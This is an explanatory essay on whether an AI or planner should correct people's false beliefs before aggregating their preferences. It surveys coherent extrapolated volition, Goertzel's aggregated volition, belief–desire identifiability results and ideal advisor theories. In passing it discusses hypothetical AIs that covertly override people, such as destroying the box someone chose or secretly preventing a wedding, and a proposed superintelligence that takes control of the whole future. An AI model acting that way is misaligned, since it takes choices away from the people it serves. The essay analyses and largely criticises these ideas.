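# Correcting False Beliefs Before Combining People's Preferences

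## What it means to correct beliefs before combining preferences

People often want something because of what they believe about it, and the belief can be false. A patient with a cold asks her doctor for an antibiotic because she thinks it will cure her, although antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. A doctor, government or AI system that has to act on what people want can take such a request as it stands, or can first work out what the person would want if they knew the truth. When many people are involved, the planner has to decide before any vote or tally whether to count what they say or what they would say if they had the facts right. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about this. In writing on AI, much of the discussion starts from a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how to make a very powerful AI safe for humanity.

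### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) opens with an example in which one of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. His helper knows that it is in B. The paper lists six things the helper could do, which differ in what happens to Fred's belief and to his request. The labels in the last column are not Yudkowsky's.

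| What the helper does | What Fred believes | What Fred gets | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises him to ask for B | The truth, if he trusts the advice | Whatever he then chooses | Informing |
| Opens the boxes and lets him look | The truth | Whatever he then chooses | Informing |
| Lets him take A and learn from it | The truth, once he opens A | The box he asked for, empty | Informing, too late for this choice |
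| Quietly moves the diamond into A | The same as before, and now it is true | The box he asked for, with the diamond | Correcting only a model of Fred |
| Hands him B | The falsehood, until he opens B | A box he did not ask for, with the diamond | Overriding |
| Destroys A with a flamethrower | The falsehood | No chance of the box he asked for | Overriding |

Informing Fred changes what he believes and leaves the choice to him. Correcting only a model of Fred means leaving his beliefs alone and working out what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Overriding him means acting on that answer while he still asks for box A. Correcting the model is only a calculation, and the helper who burns box A has done the same one as the helper who moves the diamond. Moving the diamond is unusual because the helper tells Fred nothing and refuses him nothing. Real helpers seldom have that option;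 a doctor, for example, can't make the antibiotic work on the cold.

Yudkowsky explains the problem with giving Fred box A, the box he asked for, in four ways. Fred would have been happier with B. He will predictably look back and wish he had taken B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known a simple fact.

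All four agree in the diamond case, which is why it is so easy, but they can disagree. Suppose a woman asks for a recording of a piece by her favourite composer, and the piece is really by one of his pupils. She hears it, loves it and never finds out. She is happy and regrets nothing, but she did not get what she wanted, and she would have picked another record had she known. Correcting her belief before counting her preference means going by what she wanted and would have chosen, even when she feels no disappointment or regret.

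### Belief, desire and the informed preference

Fred's *stated preference* is what he says he wants or chooses now, whatever beliefs it rests on. In the example, it is box A. It rests on a *factual belief*, which is a belief about how the world is that evidence can support or refute. His *underlying desire* is what he wants for its own sake, here the diamond. (He may want the diamond only to sell it, but the example treats it as something he wants for its own sake.) His *informed preference* is what he would prefer if true beliefs replaced the relevant false ones, which is box B. *Correction* means replacing those false beliefs with true ones, whether in Fred's own mind or only in a model of him.

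Suppose Fred is 90 per cent sure the diamond is in box A rather than box B, and that he values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0. Box A is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 to him, and box B is worth 0.1. The helper has seen the diamond and gives it zero probability of being in A. Fred's informed preference uses his own values but the helper's probabilities, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1.

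*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same distinction between a person's beliefs and their "tastes". It presents this as a difficulty for machines that learn what people want by observing their preferences, because a human and an AI with identical tastes can still decide differently if they believe different things.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change their users' preferences, cites earlier research by the same group, which found that inaccurate folk theories could shape students' educational preferences and that correcting those theories changed the preferences. Whether a planner could have predicted the new preferences is a separate question. The paper applies its principle only to errors of fact, not to moral disagreement, and adds that judgements about who is in error can themselves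 be uncertain.

*Aggregation* means combining many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Correcting false beliefs before this step can change the result. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's ideas, describes someone who doesn't want to die but asks for orange juice when the orange juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. Suppose two people ask for it, and neither knows about the poison. If a planner counts their stated preferences, the poisoned juice gets both votes. A different voting rule would not help, because any rule that respects unanimous agreement must choose the orange juice. If the planner corrects their beliefs before counting, the orange juice gets no votes, and the two can have another juice they both like.

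But correcting beliefs first is also risky. Ordinary people's mistakes can partly cancel out, as when one voter overrates a new bridge and another underrates it, but a mistake by the planner shifts every corrected preference in the same direction. This risk doesn't arise in the juice example, which stipulates that the helper is right about the poison.

### If people knew more

Yudkowsky built the diamond example to introduce a much larger proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). Under CEV, an AI far more capable than humans would do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up longer together. It would act only to the extent that those wishes agree. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the motive is that people's current wishes are probably confused, biased and ignorant, so an AI would be making a mistake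 if it simply acted on them.

Only the "knew more" clause concerns false beliefs directly, and Yudkowsky returns to the boxes to explain it. Fred says he wants box A, but if he knew the diamond was in box B, he would predictably say he wanted B. The extrapolation depends on that prediction. Yudkowsky allows for a Fred who refuses even to consider that he might be wrong, or to discuss what should happen if he is, but who would still be indignant to find A empty. This Fred has no clear wish to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky calls his volition on this problem "muddled".

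This clause changes only what Fred knows, while the others change how he reasons, what sort of man he is or whom he has lived among. That seems a modest change, but how modest it is depends on how much he learns. In 2004 the example was a single fact about a box. In the Arbital version, the condition is that people "knew everything the AI knew", which for a superintelligence would be more than any human could take in. Fred would plainly still be Fred after learning one more fact, but it is much less obvious who he would be after learning all of that.

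*Position* (2026), which calls for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, argues that people can already use this part of CEV, because accuracy is built into the extrapolation and, unlike CEV's final output, can be checked against the world today. This is true of the facts but less true of what a person would want if they knew them. Anyone can open box B and see the diamond, but any claim about what Fred would want if he knew it was there is a prediction, which nobody can check directly while he remains uninformed.

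### Mijic's requirement and Goertzel's reply

In 2010 Roko Mijic, who was working on variants of CEV, turned the clause into a general requirement. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who works on building artificial general intelligence, reports it in a blog post of March that year. According to Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Mijic named five properties that a superintelligence should have:

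- It takes most of its goals from human minds while it runs, and not from its programmers beforehand.
- It uses its superhuman grasp of facts to "modify preferences or desires that are based upon false factual beliefs".
- It is the only superintelligence, and it takes control of the whole future.
- People's preferences, singly or as a group, go through reflection and revision.
- The preferences of a whole group combine somehow.

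"Modify" is ambiguous. An AI could modify Fred's preference by showing him the inside of the boxes, or it could change an entry in its model of Fred and never speak to him. The wording that Goertzel reports fits both. It is also a list of properties, which doesn't set an order of steps, although the natural reading is that the AI corrects beliefs and then combines the results.

Goertzel liked the requirements about human minds, reflection and combination, but thought it too early to decide on a single superintelligence. He found the requirement about facts "problematic, if enforced too harshly", because people adapt their beliefs and goals to the false things they believe, which makes it hard to tell how they would react to the truth. A future AI might be able to predict this, but he considered it speculative to count on that. He added that each person's reaction will also depend on the reactions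 of the people around them, and that minds and societies are complex, perhaps chaotic systems that may be hard for even a superintelligence to predict. He concluded that there should be "a bias toward factual correctness", but that it should not override individual preferences and attitudes in every case.

His own alternative is coherent aggregated volition (CAV), which the discussion forum and wiki LessWrong describes as a combination of humanity's present goals and beliefs. CAV therefore weighs evidence while combining them rather than beforehand.

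The paragraph doesn't distinguish between a claim about prediction, a claim about society and a claim about respect. Each could be true while the others are false, and they are not all objections to the same acts.

Fred's reaction to the truth about box A is easy to predict because nothing else in his life depends on the box. Reactions are harder to predict for the beliefs Goertzel has in mind, which people have built other parts of their lives on. Yudkowsky's essay includes one such belief. Fred's people believe in celestial beings of pure energy who hate nobody, and Fred hopes to become one. An extrapolation of his growth shows this desire deepening over the years, even after he learns that the beings are a myth. But Yudkowsky stipulates that result. A real Fred might give up the goal along with the myth, or cling to both. How often people's goals survive the loss of the beliefs they grew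 up around is an empirical question that a thought experiment cannot answer. The difficulty also applies mainly to correcting a model of Fred, since a helper who tells Fred himself the truth does not have to guess how he will react.

The social claim is separate, because it could hold even if we knew everything about each person individually. Suppose a town marches every year in memory of a miracle that never happened. If only one resident learns the truth, she keeps marching because all her neighbours do. If everyone learns it, those who marched only because they believed in the miracle stay home, the procession shrinks, and she loses interest too. Her informed preference therefore depends on whether her neighbours are also informed. If cases like this are common, a planner cannot correct people's beliefs one person at a time and then add up the resulting preferences.

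Yudkowsky anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that the model should not treat people as if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell, and that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, "but no more so than individual volition". His answer was for the AI to estimate how unpredictable the outcome is and hold back where it is very unpredictable. The two men agree on much of the difficulty but differ over whether an AI that measures its own uncertainty has dealt with it.

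Elsewhere in his post, Goertzel argues from respect by adapting one of Yudkowsky's examples. In the original, Fred decides to kill Steve out of a hatred he would later disown, and Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel keeps the wording but changes the murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother, and a wiser Fred would reject the wish. Few people want a machine to decide that. Goertzel says that part of being Fred is finding this out for himself, and that an AI that decides it for him and arranges his world accordingly takes something away from him even if it is right.

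The swap is effective, but it shows less about false beliefs than it seems to, because Fred's trouble with Susie is an unconscious motive rather than a mistake about the world. The example mostly counts against the clause about becoming the people we wish we were. Suppose instead that Susie is already married and Fred doesn't know. Telling him would be ordinary decency. Secretly preventing the wedding while he goes on planning it is the sort of thing Goertzel objects to, and perfect prediction would not make it any better.

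Goertzel does not say how strong the "bias" should be or which attitudes people may keep when the facts contradict them. It lies somewhere between Mijic's requirement, which as reported has no exceptions, and the much weaker rule in *Constructive Alignment*, under which a system only has to avoid making the errors behind people's preferences worse on average over time. Goertzel was not sure that he and Mijic disagreed, and whether they do depends on what "modify" means. Their positions conflict if Mijic's AI revises people's wishes for them in a model and then acts on the model regardless of what they say. If it instead tells people the truth and lets them revise their own wishes, Goertzel's worry about respect hardly applies.

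## Separating a false belief from the desire behind it

An AI that revises people's wishes in a model, rather than telling them the truth, has to decide which part of a wish is a belief about the world and which part is a desire. Decision theory offers a simple method that works well in principle, but using it requires already knowing what the person believes and wants.

### Changing the probabilities and keeping the values

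Decision theorists score an option by its *expected utility*. They list the ways the option could turn out, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value to the person, and add up the results:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

As in Fred's case, correction changes only the probabilities, which stand for the person's beliefs, and keeps her values.

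Suppose a patient, Nora, values a treatment at +10 if it goes well and −40 if it harms her, and values refusing it at 0. She thinks the chance of harm is 30 per cent, so the treatment's expected value to her is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, and she refuses. The true chance is 1 per cent, which makes the expected value 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−40) = 9.5, so her informed preference is to accept. Harm is still worth −40 to her. Correcting her belief changes only the treatment's expected value, because she cares about the treatment only for its outcomes.

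Correcting a false belief doesn't always change the choice. With these values, the treatment is worth having only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If the true figure had been 25 per cent, Nora would have been wrong about the risk but would still have had good reason to refuse.

Victor knows that the risk is 1 per cent. He refuses treatment because he can't bear doctors handling him. Being treated is itself worth −50 to him, whatever the outcome, so his total is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. He has no false belief about the treatment, so correction changes nothing. Even if the treatment had no risk, his total would be −40.

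Ruth knows the risk too, but she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that God will punish her for accepting, and she values that punishment at −100. Her total is also 9.5 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40.5. Her refusal depends on a belief, because "God will punish me" is a claim about what will happen, and she assigns it a probability. A planner might mistakenly attribute her refusal to a desire, like Victor's, because it is a matter of faith. If the planner sets the probability of punishment to zero, Ruth's total rises to 9.5 and her informed preference is to accept.

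Whether the planner should correct Ruth's belief depends on the claim. If she believed that everyone who takes the treatment dies within a year, hospital records could settle the question, but no record can show whether she would be punished after death. A planner who sets the probability of that punishment to zero is replacing her opinion with his own, and it is doubtful that this counts as correcting a factual belief. Ruth may also want to obey God whether or not he punishes anyone, in which case her refusal comes partly from a desire.

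| Patient | Reason for refusing | Value of treatment now | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent | −5 | 9.5 |
| Victor | Being treated is itself worth −50 | −40.5 | −40.5 |
| Ruth | Sees a 50 per cent chance of a punishment worth −100 | −40.5 | 9.5 if the planner rejects the claim, −40.5 if he leaves it alone |

All three patients say no, so the doctor can't tell from the answer alone which of them she is talking to. Further offers would help her identify Nora, who would accept a treatment she believed was safe enough. They would not help her tell Victor from Ruth, because both subtract 50 from the value of any treatment and so give the same answer however the risks and benefits change.

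### Why choices alone do not settle the matter

Even Nora's choices could be made by someone with no false beliefs. Her total of −5 is the sum of two products, 7 for the good outcome and −12 for the harm. Another woman who knows the true risk could arrive at the same products, with 0.99 × 7.07 and 0.01 × (−1,200). The harm matters thirty times as much to her as it does to Nora. As long as that factor applies to everything that happens in the case of harm, including money, the two women make the same choices among all treatments and all bets on the outcome. Correcting false beliefs would reverse Nora's refusal but not the other woman's.

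Economists usually rule out the double by assuming *state independence*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. The statistician Leonard Savage used this assumption, along with others, to prove that a person's choices can be written as probabilities times values. The assumption lets a planner infer people's beliefs from their bets. If £10 is worth the same to Nora whether she is injured or healthy, the odds she accepts on a bet about her injury show how likely she thinks it is.

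The assumption often fails in the cases where a planner would want to use it. Suppose money is worth only half as much to Nora if the treatment injures her. She still puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent, but she will bet like someone who puts it at about 18 per cent. That is below the break-even point, so a planner who trusts the bets will conclude that risk can't explain her refusal. He will wrongly infer that she, like Victor, dislikes the treatment itself.

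Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, saw in 2009 that this matters for CEV. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, he points out that CEV treats people's values with much more respect than their beliefs, although the same preferences can usually be split into probabilities and values in many ways. When a commenter replied that the choice of split doesn't affect behaviour, Dai answered that it does affect CEV, and that if it shouldn't, this would seem to be an argument against CEV. He also tentatively suggested why people have the split they do. People who start from common beliefs and differ mostly in values can tell each other their conclusions without handing over all the evidence, and evolution may have favoured that. If he is right, the split is more than an arbitrary way of describing people's preferences.

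*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a broader result. The paper models a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. The paper proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function.

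More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can already predict everything the person will do. One would expect simplicity to help instead. Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simple ones. So the paper measures the length of the shortest computer program that describes each explanation, and finds that some absurd explanations are among the shortest. Applied to Victor, three of them run as follows:

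- He wants nothing, and refuses out of fixed habit.
- He wants precisely whatever he does at each moment, and so never makes a mistake.
- He wants the opposite of whatever he does, and gets it wrong every time.

Each of these needs only a record of his behaviour and a line or two of code. A sensible account is much longer, because it also has to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it operates. Worse, for any sensible account there is another of about the same length that reverses both his desires and the way he pursues them.

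These results have limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the paper has to assume a "reasonable" one. The paper conjectures that every sensible account is long, and supports this with qualitative arguments but no proof. The range of planners it allows is also enormous. Assuming that Victor pursues what he wants in the light of what he believes already excludes the account in which he always gets it wrong. But that assumption did not come from watching Victor, which is the paper's main point. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and they argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Even if we assume that Victor is sensible, we still can't tell him apart from Ruth.

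Other information can separate the belief from the desire. The doctor can ask Ruth what she expects to happen, or find out what Nora has read about the treatment. Knowing people's tastes also helps. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper named Ben who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If an AI already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has evidence that he made a mistake.

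### Inferring false beliefs from behaviour

Several researchers have built this kind of reasoning into algorithms. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave a program the path a character took through a small grid of streets to a restaurant. The program models many possible characters, who differ in what they like, which restaurants they think are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how erratically they act. It calculates how likely each one would be to take that path, and uses the results to assign a probability to each combination of beliefs and desires.

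In one episode, the character takes a long route to a vegetarian café, possibly to avoid a doughnut shop on the shorter route that he knows would tempt him. The long route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If he thought it was open, the best explanation of his route is that he also likes noodles a lot. If he knew it was closed, his route is no evidence of whether he likes noodles. The program keeps both possibilities and records which tastes go with each belief, instead of making a single guess about what he likes.

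The researchers then asked people to explain the same behaviour. Forty people explained this episode, and 31 explained one in which the character sets out towards the café but ends up at a doughnut shop, although he could have gone to a nearer one. In both cases, the three likeliest kinds of explanation were the same for the program and the people, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54 per cent still thought he preferred the café, though the margin of error was seven points, so the majority is uncertain. The program gave that answer a probability of 59 per cent.

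These experiments tested whether the program's inferences about strangers match people's, but could not test whether those inferences are correct, because the character was invented and had no real beliefs. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why this matters, since the program's inferences may match human judgements because both rely on the same assumptions about how people behave, and both would then be wrong in the same way about anyone who behaves differently.

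A different approach starts from situations in which the researcher already knows what the person wants. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied mistaken beliefs about how things work, such as how a vehicle responds to its controls. Someone who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly for the road as he imagined it. The method assumes that people act nearly optimally given their own picture of the world, and it has three steps:

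1. Record what the person does in tasks whose goals are known.
2. Find the beliefs about cause and effect that would make those actions sensible.
3. Use those beliefs in a new task to work out what the person is trying to do.

The calculation is the same sum of probability times value, extended over many moves. Each action's score is the reward the person expects from it plus the value of the position she expects to reach, and she is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. Her expectations come from her beliefs about the physics, not from the real physics. Most earlier methods assumed the person's beliefs were true and solved for the rewards, while Reddy's group fixes the rewards in the training tasks and solves for the beliefs.

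One training task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions in all of them. They can also restrict the beliefs to results that some action could really have produced. The method could in principle work without known goals, but they found that the right beliefs were then usually too hard to recover.

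The first test used simulated users with false beliefs. A standard algorithm learned the wrong goals when it assumed these users understood their world, but learned accurate ones when given their estimated beliefs. Then 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The system used these beliefs to help players by working out where they expected a key press to take the craft, then carrying out the action that would actually take it there.

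This is good evidence that an algorithm can separate belief from desire when someone specifies the desire. A planner could do the same with Nora by paying her for accurate guesses about how other patients will fare. He can be fairly sure that she wants the money, so he could infer from her guesses what she thinks of the risk. Money is also worth the same to her whether or not a stranger recovers, which avoids the problem with bets on her own health. The method is harder to apply to Ruth, because a stranger's recovery has no bearing on divine punishment, and most choices that depend on her belief also depend on her other religious commitments. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed during observation and that the system has an accurate model of the world.

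Work since 2025 has gone in opposite directions. De Font-Reaulx wants more structure in the models. He argues that a list of how much a person values each thing leaves out why she values it, and therefore the beliefs involved. In his formula, an outcome's value is the value she gives it for its own sake, which may be zero, plus the value of the difference she thinks it makes to other things she values. Suppose Miriam values getting flu at −20 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks that a vaccination will cut her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. The vaccination is then worth 20 × 0.2 = 4 to her. If she comes to believe that it does nothing, its value falls to zero, and so does the value of anything she wanted only in order to get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx does not test the formula on behaviour, and he leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because of a false belief that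 it hardly affects their health.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead has the machine learn one overall score for each option directly from a person's choices, without assuming state independence or separating beliefs from values. This avoids mistaking Nora for Victor, because the machine does not try to determine which of them it is dealing with. But the score contains no separate probability to correct. The machine can learn that Nora refuses, but it would need something beyond this score to work out that she would accept if she knew the risk.

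### Loynd's objection

All these methods assume that the desire remains once the false belief is removed. Ricky Loynd doubted this in June 2007, in a comment on the blog of the Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's proposal. He was summarizing a point that he and Roko Mijic were both making, nearly three years before Goertzel reported Mijic's requirement.

Loynd thought the motive behind CEV reasonable, but he argued that most human goals contain further beliefs and expectations. If those are removed, the next layer contains more, until only biological drives remain, which animals have too. Victor's −50, which looked like a plain desire, may contain such beliefs. If the doctor asks why he can't bear doctors handling him, he may say that it makes him look weak in front of his sons, which is a belief about his sons that could be false. If she asks why he minds looking weak,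 he may say that sons stop respecting weak fathers, which is another belief.

Loynd also argued from grief. When someone we love dies, we mourn what the person had become over a lifetime, including beliefs that were correct, mistaken or impossible to settle. We don't mourn their mixture of biological drives, since an identical twin might still carry the same genes. If an AI models people by replacing their beliefs with its own, it discards what we value in them, unless someone can say exactly which beliefs it should replace. He thought easy examples do not show that anyone can identify those beliefs in general.

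The claim about layers is plausible. De Font-Reaulx's formula describes the same structure, and he quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. The conclusion about drives follows less easily, because correction replaces false beliefs instead of just removing them. It changes only the layers that rest on a mistake, so if Victor's sons really would respect him less, his −50 stays the same. Loynd's worry is stronger against an AI that overwrites everything a person believes, including hopes and convictions that no evidence could settle, because everyone in its model would then have the same outlook.

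It is also unclear whether the chain has to end in drives. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Dai imagined a creature with two parts. An unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power, and it can give the conscious "slave" new desires, such as a passion for number theory, because a good mathematician gains status. The slave doesn't know this and loves mathematics for its own sake. If the person is the whole creature, the love of mathematics is only a means to status, much as Loynd would predict. But if the person is only the conscious part, that love is an underlying desire, and correcting the slave's beliefs about numbers would not remove it. Dai did not settle whether the person is the whole creature or the conscious part.

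People may not know which of their desires are only means to something else. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* offered a variation on Fred's boxes, in which people perhaps value blue boxes because their ancestors could always exchange one for food at a jeweller's, and don't know about any diamond. The reply was that extrapolation is meant to untangle such values. That states the aim, but people can't help by reporting a distinction they have never made.

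### A matter of degree, or of procedure

Loynd's comment came up again about two and a half years later, in the discussion under Dai's post on the master and the slave. By then Mijic had moved to a milder view. He wrote that CEV works to the extent that a person's beliefs and desires are separate. He thought everyone has some separation, and that some people have enough for there to be a fairly clear way to help them. His example of a hard case was the man behind Time Cube, a website which claimed that each day is really four simultaneous days. Mijic guessed that little of the man's outlook would remain without the false beliefs, and that no single way of extrapolating him would be correct, though he said he was very uncertain about this.

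He compared the problem to medicine, which has surgery, drugs and the germ theory of disease but no single theory of healing. On this view, a planner can correct Nora's belief about the risk without a general account of human desire. That answers Loynd's demand for a general line, but it leaves some people out. Another commenter suggested that much of an AI's work might be telling people how much there was to disentangle and talking with them.

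One participant described how an AI could cleanly separate beliefs from desires. If a mind has a distinct part that predicts the world, the AI can set that part's predictions to the truth and see what the rest of the mind then tries to achieve. The method depends on the mind having such a part, and someone replying in the thread questioned it even for minds that do. On one interpretation, the probabilities people start from, before any evidence, partly reflect how much they care about different possible worlds. On that view, an AI could still correct errors of calculation, but replacing the starting probabilities with "the truth" would change what the person wants.

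The other reply to Loynd was that he and Mijic were looking in the wrong place for the boundary between beliefs and desires. The commenter pointed out that nobody can give the yield strength of a car, although engineers can say a great deal about how a car will behave from a full description of its parts. Likewise, there may be no neat boundary within a person. It could instead lie in the procedure that uses a detailed description of her to work out what she would want if she were wiser and better informed.

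That removes the need to find a clean division between beliefs and desires in anyone's mind, but the result then depends on which procedure the designers choose. One procedure might treat Ruth's expectation of punishment as a prediction, replace it with the AI's own estimate and conclude that she would accept the treatment. Another might treat the expectation as part of what she cares about and conclude that she would refuse. Both procedures fit every choice she has made. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, watching her for longer will not show which is correct, and the designers will have to decide on other grounds.

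## Whether the informed self speaks for the actual person

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were better informed, but they disagree about how much she would have to know. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends a version of subjectivism, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. The marriage would not benefit her, so her present desire seems to be the wrong sort. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI, and count CEV among them.

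### Three accounts of the informed self

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person's behaviour shows from her *true preferences*, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Telling Nora that the risk of harm is 1 per cent meets only part of the first condition. If she also weighed the risk carelessly, or panicked when the doctor asked, Harsanyi would correct for that too. He also excluded sadism, envy and malice when adding up people's preferences, which is a moral judgement rather than a correction of error.

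The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires themselves. He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, without praise or pressure from anyone. This process could change even Victor, who has no false beliefs about the treatment but can't bear doctors handling him. Suppose his aversion comes from one rough doctor in his childhood and would fade if he pictured often enough how gently most doctors work. Brandt would then call the aversion irrational. If it didn't fade, he would call it rational, however odd it seemed to anyone else.

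Peter Railton distinguished the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. Philosophers call the informed self an *ideal advisor*. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states the view this way: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The distinction matters because the two selves may need different things. If Fred is looking for a diamond, a Fred who knows where it is has no use for a hint, but he would want the ignorant Fred to want one.

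### One fact or all of them

Many of the examples that make these theories attractive need much less than full information. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. He will stop if he learns that it is petrol. *Minimal correction* replaces only the false belief that a choice depends on and anything else the person would have to revise as a result. *Full information* gives him every fact about his options, including what living with each would be like. As Sobel points out, Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs.

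Having full information would require a very unusual mind. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Carlsmith can create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have turned into an alien who merely started out as Carlsmith, a doubt that doesn't arise for the man with the petrol.

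Other cases are harder to classify. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he wants this out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Minimal correction seems to cover him because he has one false belief, but that belief is about himself, and correcting it changes what he wants as well as how he pursues it.

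### Whether one mind can compare every life

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. For example, a fully informed advisor should know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but after the first few she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. She could forget each kiss before the next, but to compare them she would have to remember them all at the end, which would make her someone who remembered hundreds of kisses. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limits which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

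Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a similar problem about whole lives. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. A person who tries licorice and then peach can compare them because her tastes stay the same throughout. But when she chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness, she is choosing which feelings to develop, and she must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

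Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an advisor impossible, although he agrees that imagining one leads to difficulties. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information, not to one based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. They also don't count against a doctor telling Nora the true risk. They matter more when the false belief is about what an experience is like. A man who wrongly thinks he would hate being a father can't correct this by reading a statistic, and becoming a father might change the tastes he would judge it by.

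The order in which a person learns the facts may also affect what he ends up wanting. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have come to value different things, even if he eventually read the same books.

The order in which someone learns facts makes no difference if they change only his probabilities. Suppose he puts the odds of a business succeeding at 1 to 4, and then reads two independent reports that favour success by factors of 6 and 2. His odds become 1/4 × 6 × 2 = 3, or 3 to 1, whichever report he reads first. Desires follow no such rule, because if Seneca persuades him that wealth is a distraction, he may read the next book with different interests, and the order of the books can then affect what he ends up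 wanting. Minimal correction avoids this problem when there is only one fact to learn, as there usually is, but the problem can return when someone has several false beliefs and correcting each one changes what he cares about.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel mentions a similar result from experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program. He repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs by replacing them one at a time, and sometimes ended up with a very different set even when there was a consistent one close to the original. He gives no figures, and the experiments concerned beliefs rather than desires, but they suggest that a series of small corrections can change a person more than necessary. Goertzel also thinks that Fred could develop into many future Freds, and that the average of what they want would depend on the kind of average used.

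### Advice from a stranger

Even if a fully informed advisor were possible, the actual person might have no reason to listen. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need not be connected to her motivations. Rosati thinks full information breaks this connection. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathize with the friends to understand how this makes them feel, and may therefore want her to stop. But if the woman herself has no empathy, the advisor's reason may mean nothing to her.

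The advisor might also pity her. Someone who had experienced every pleasure and insight a human life can contain might see an ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and might want things for her that she would find insulting. Minimal correction carries little of this risk, because learning where the diamond is gives Fred no reason to pity his uninformed self.

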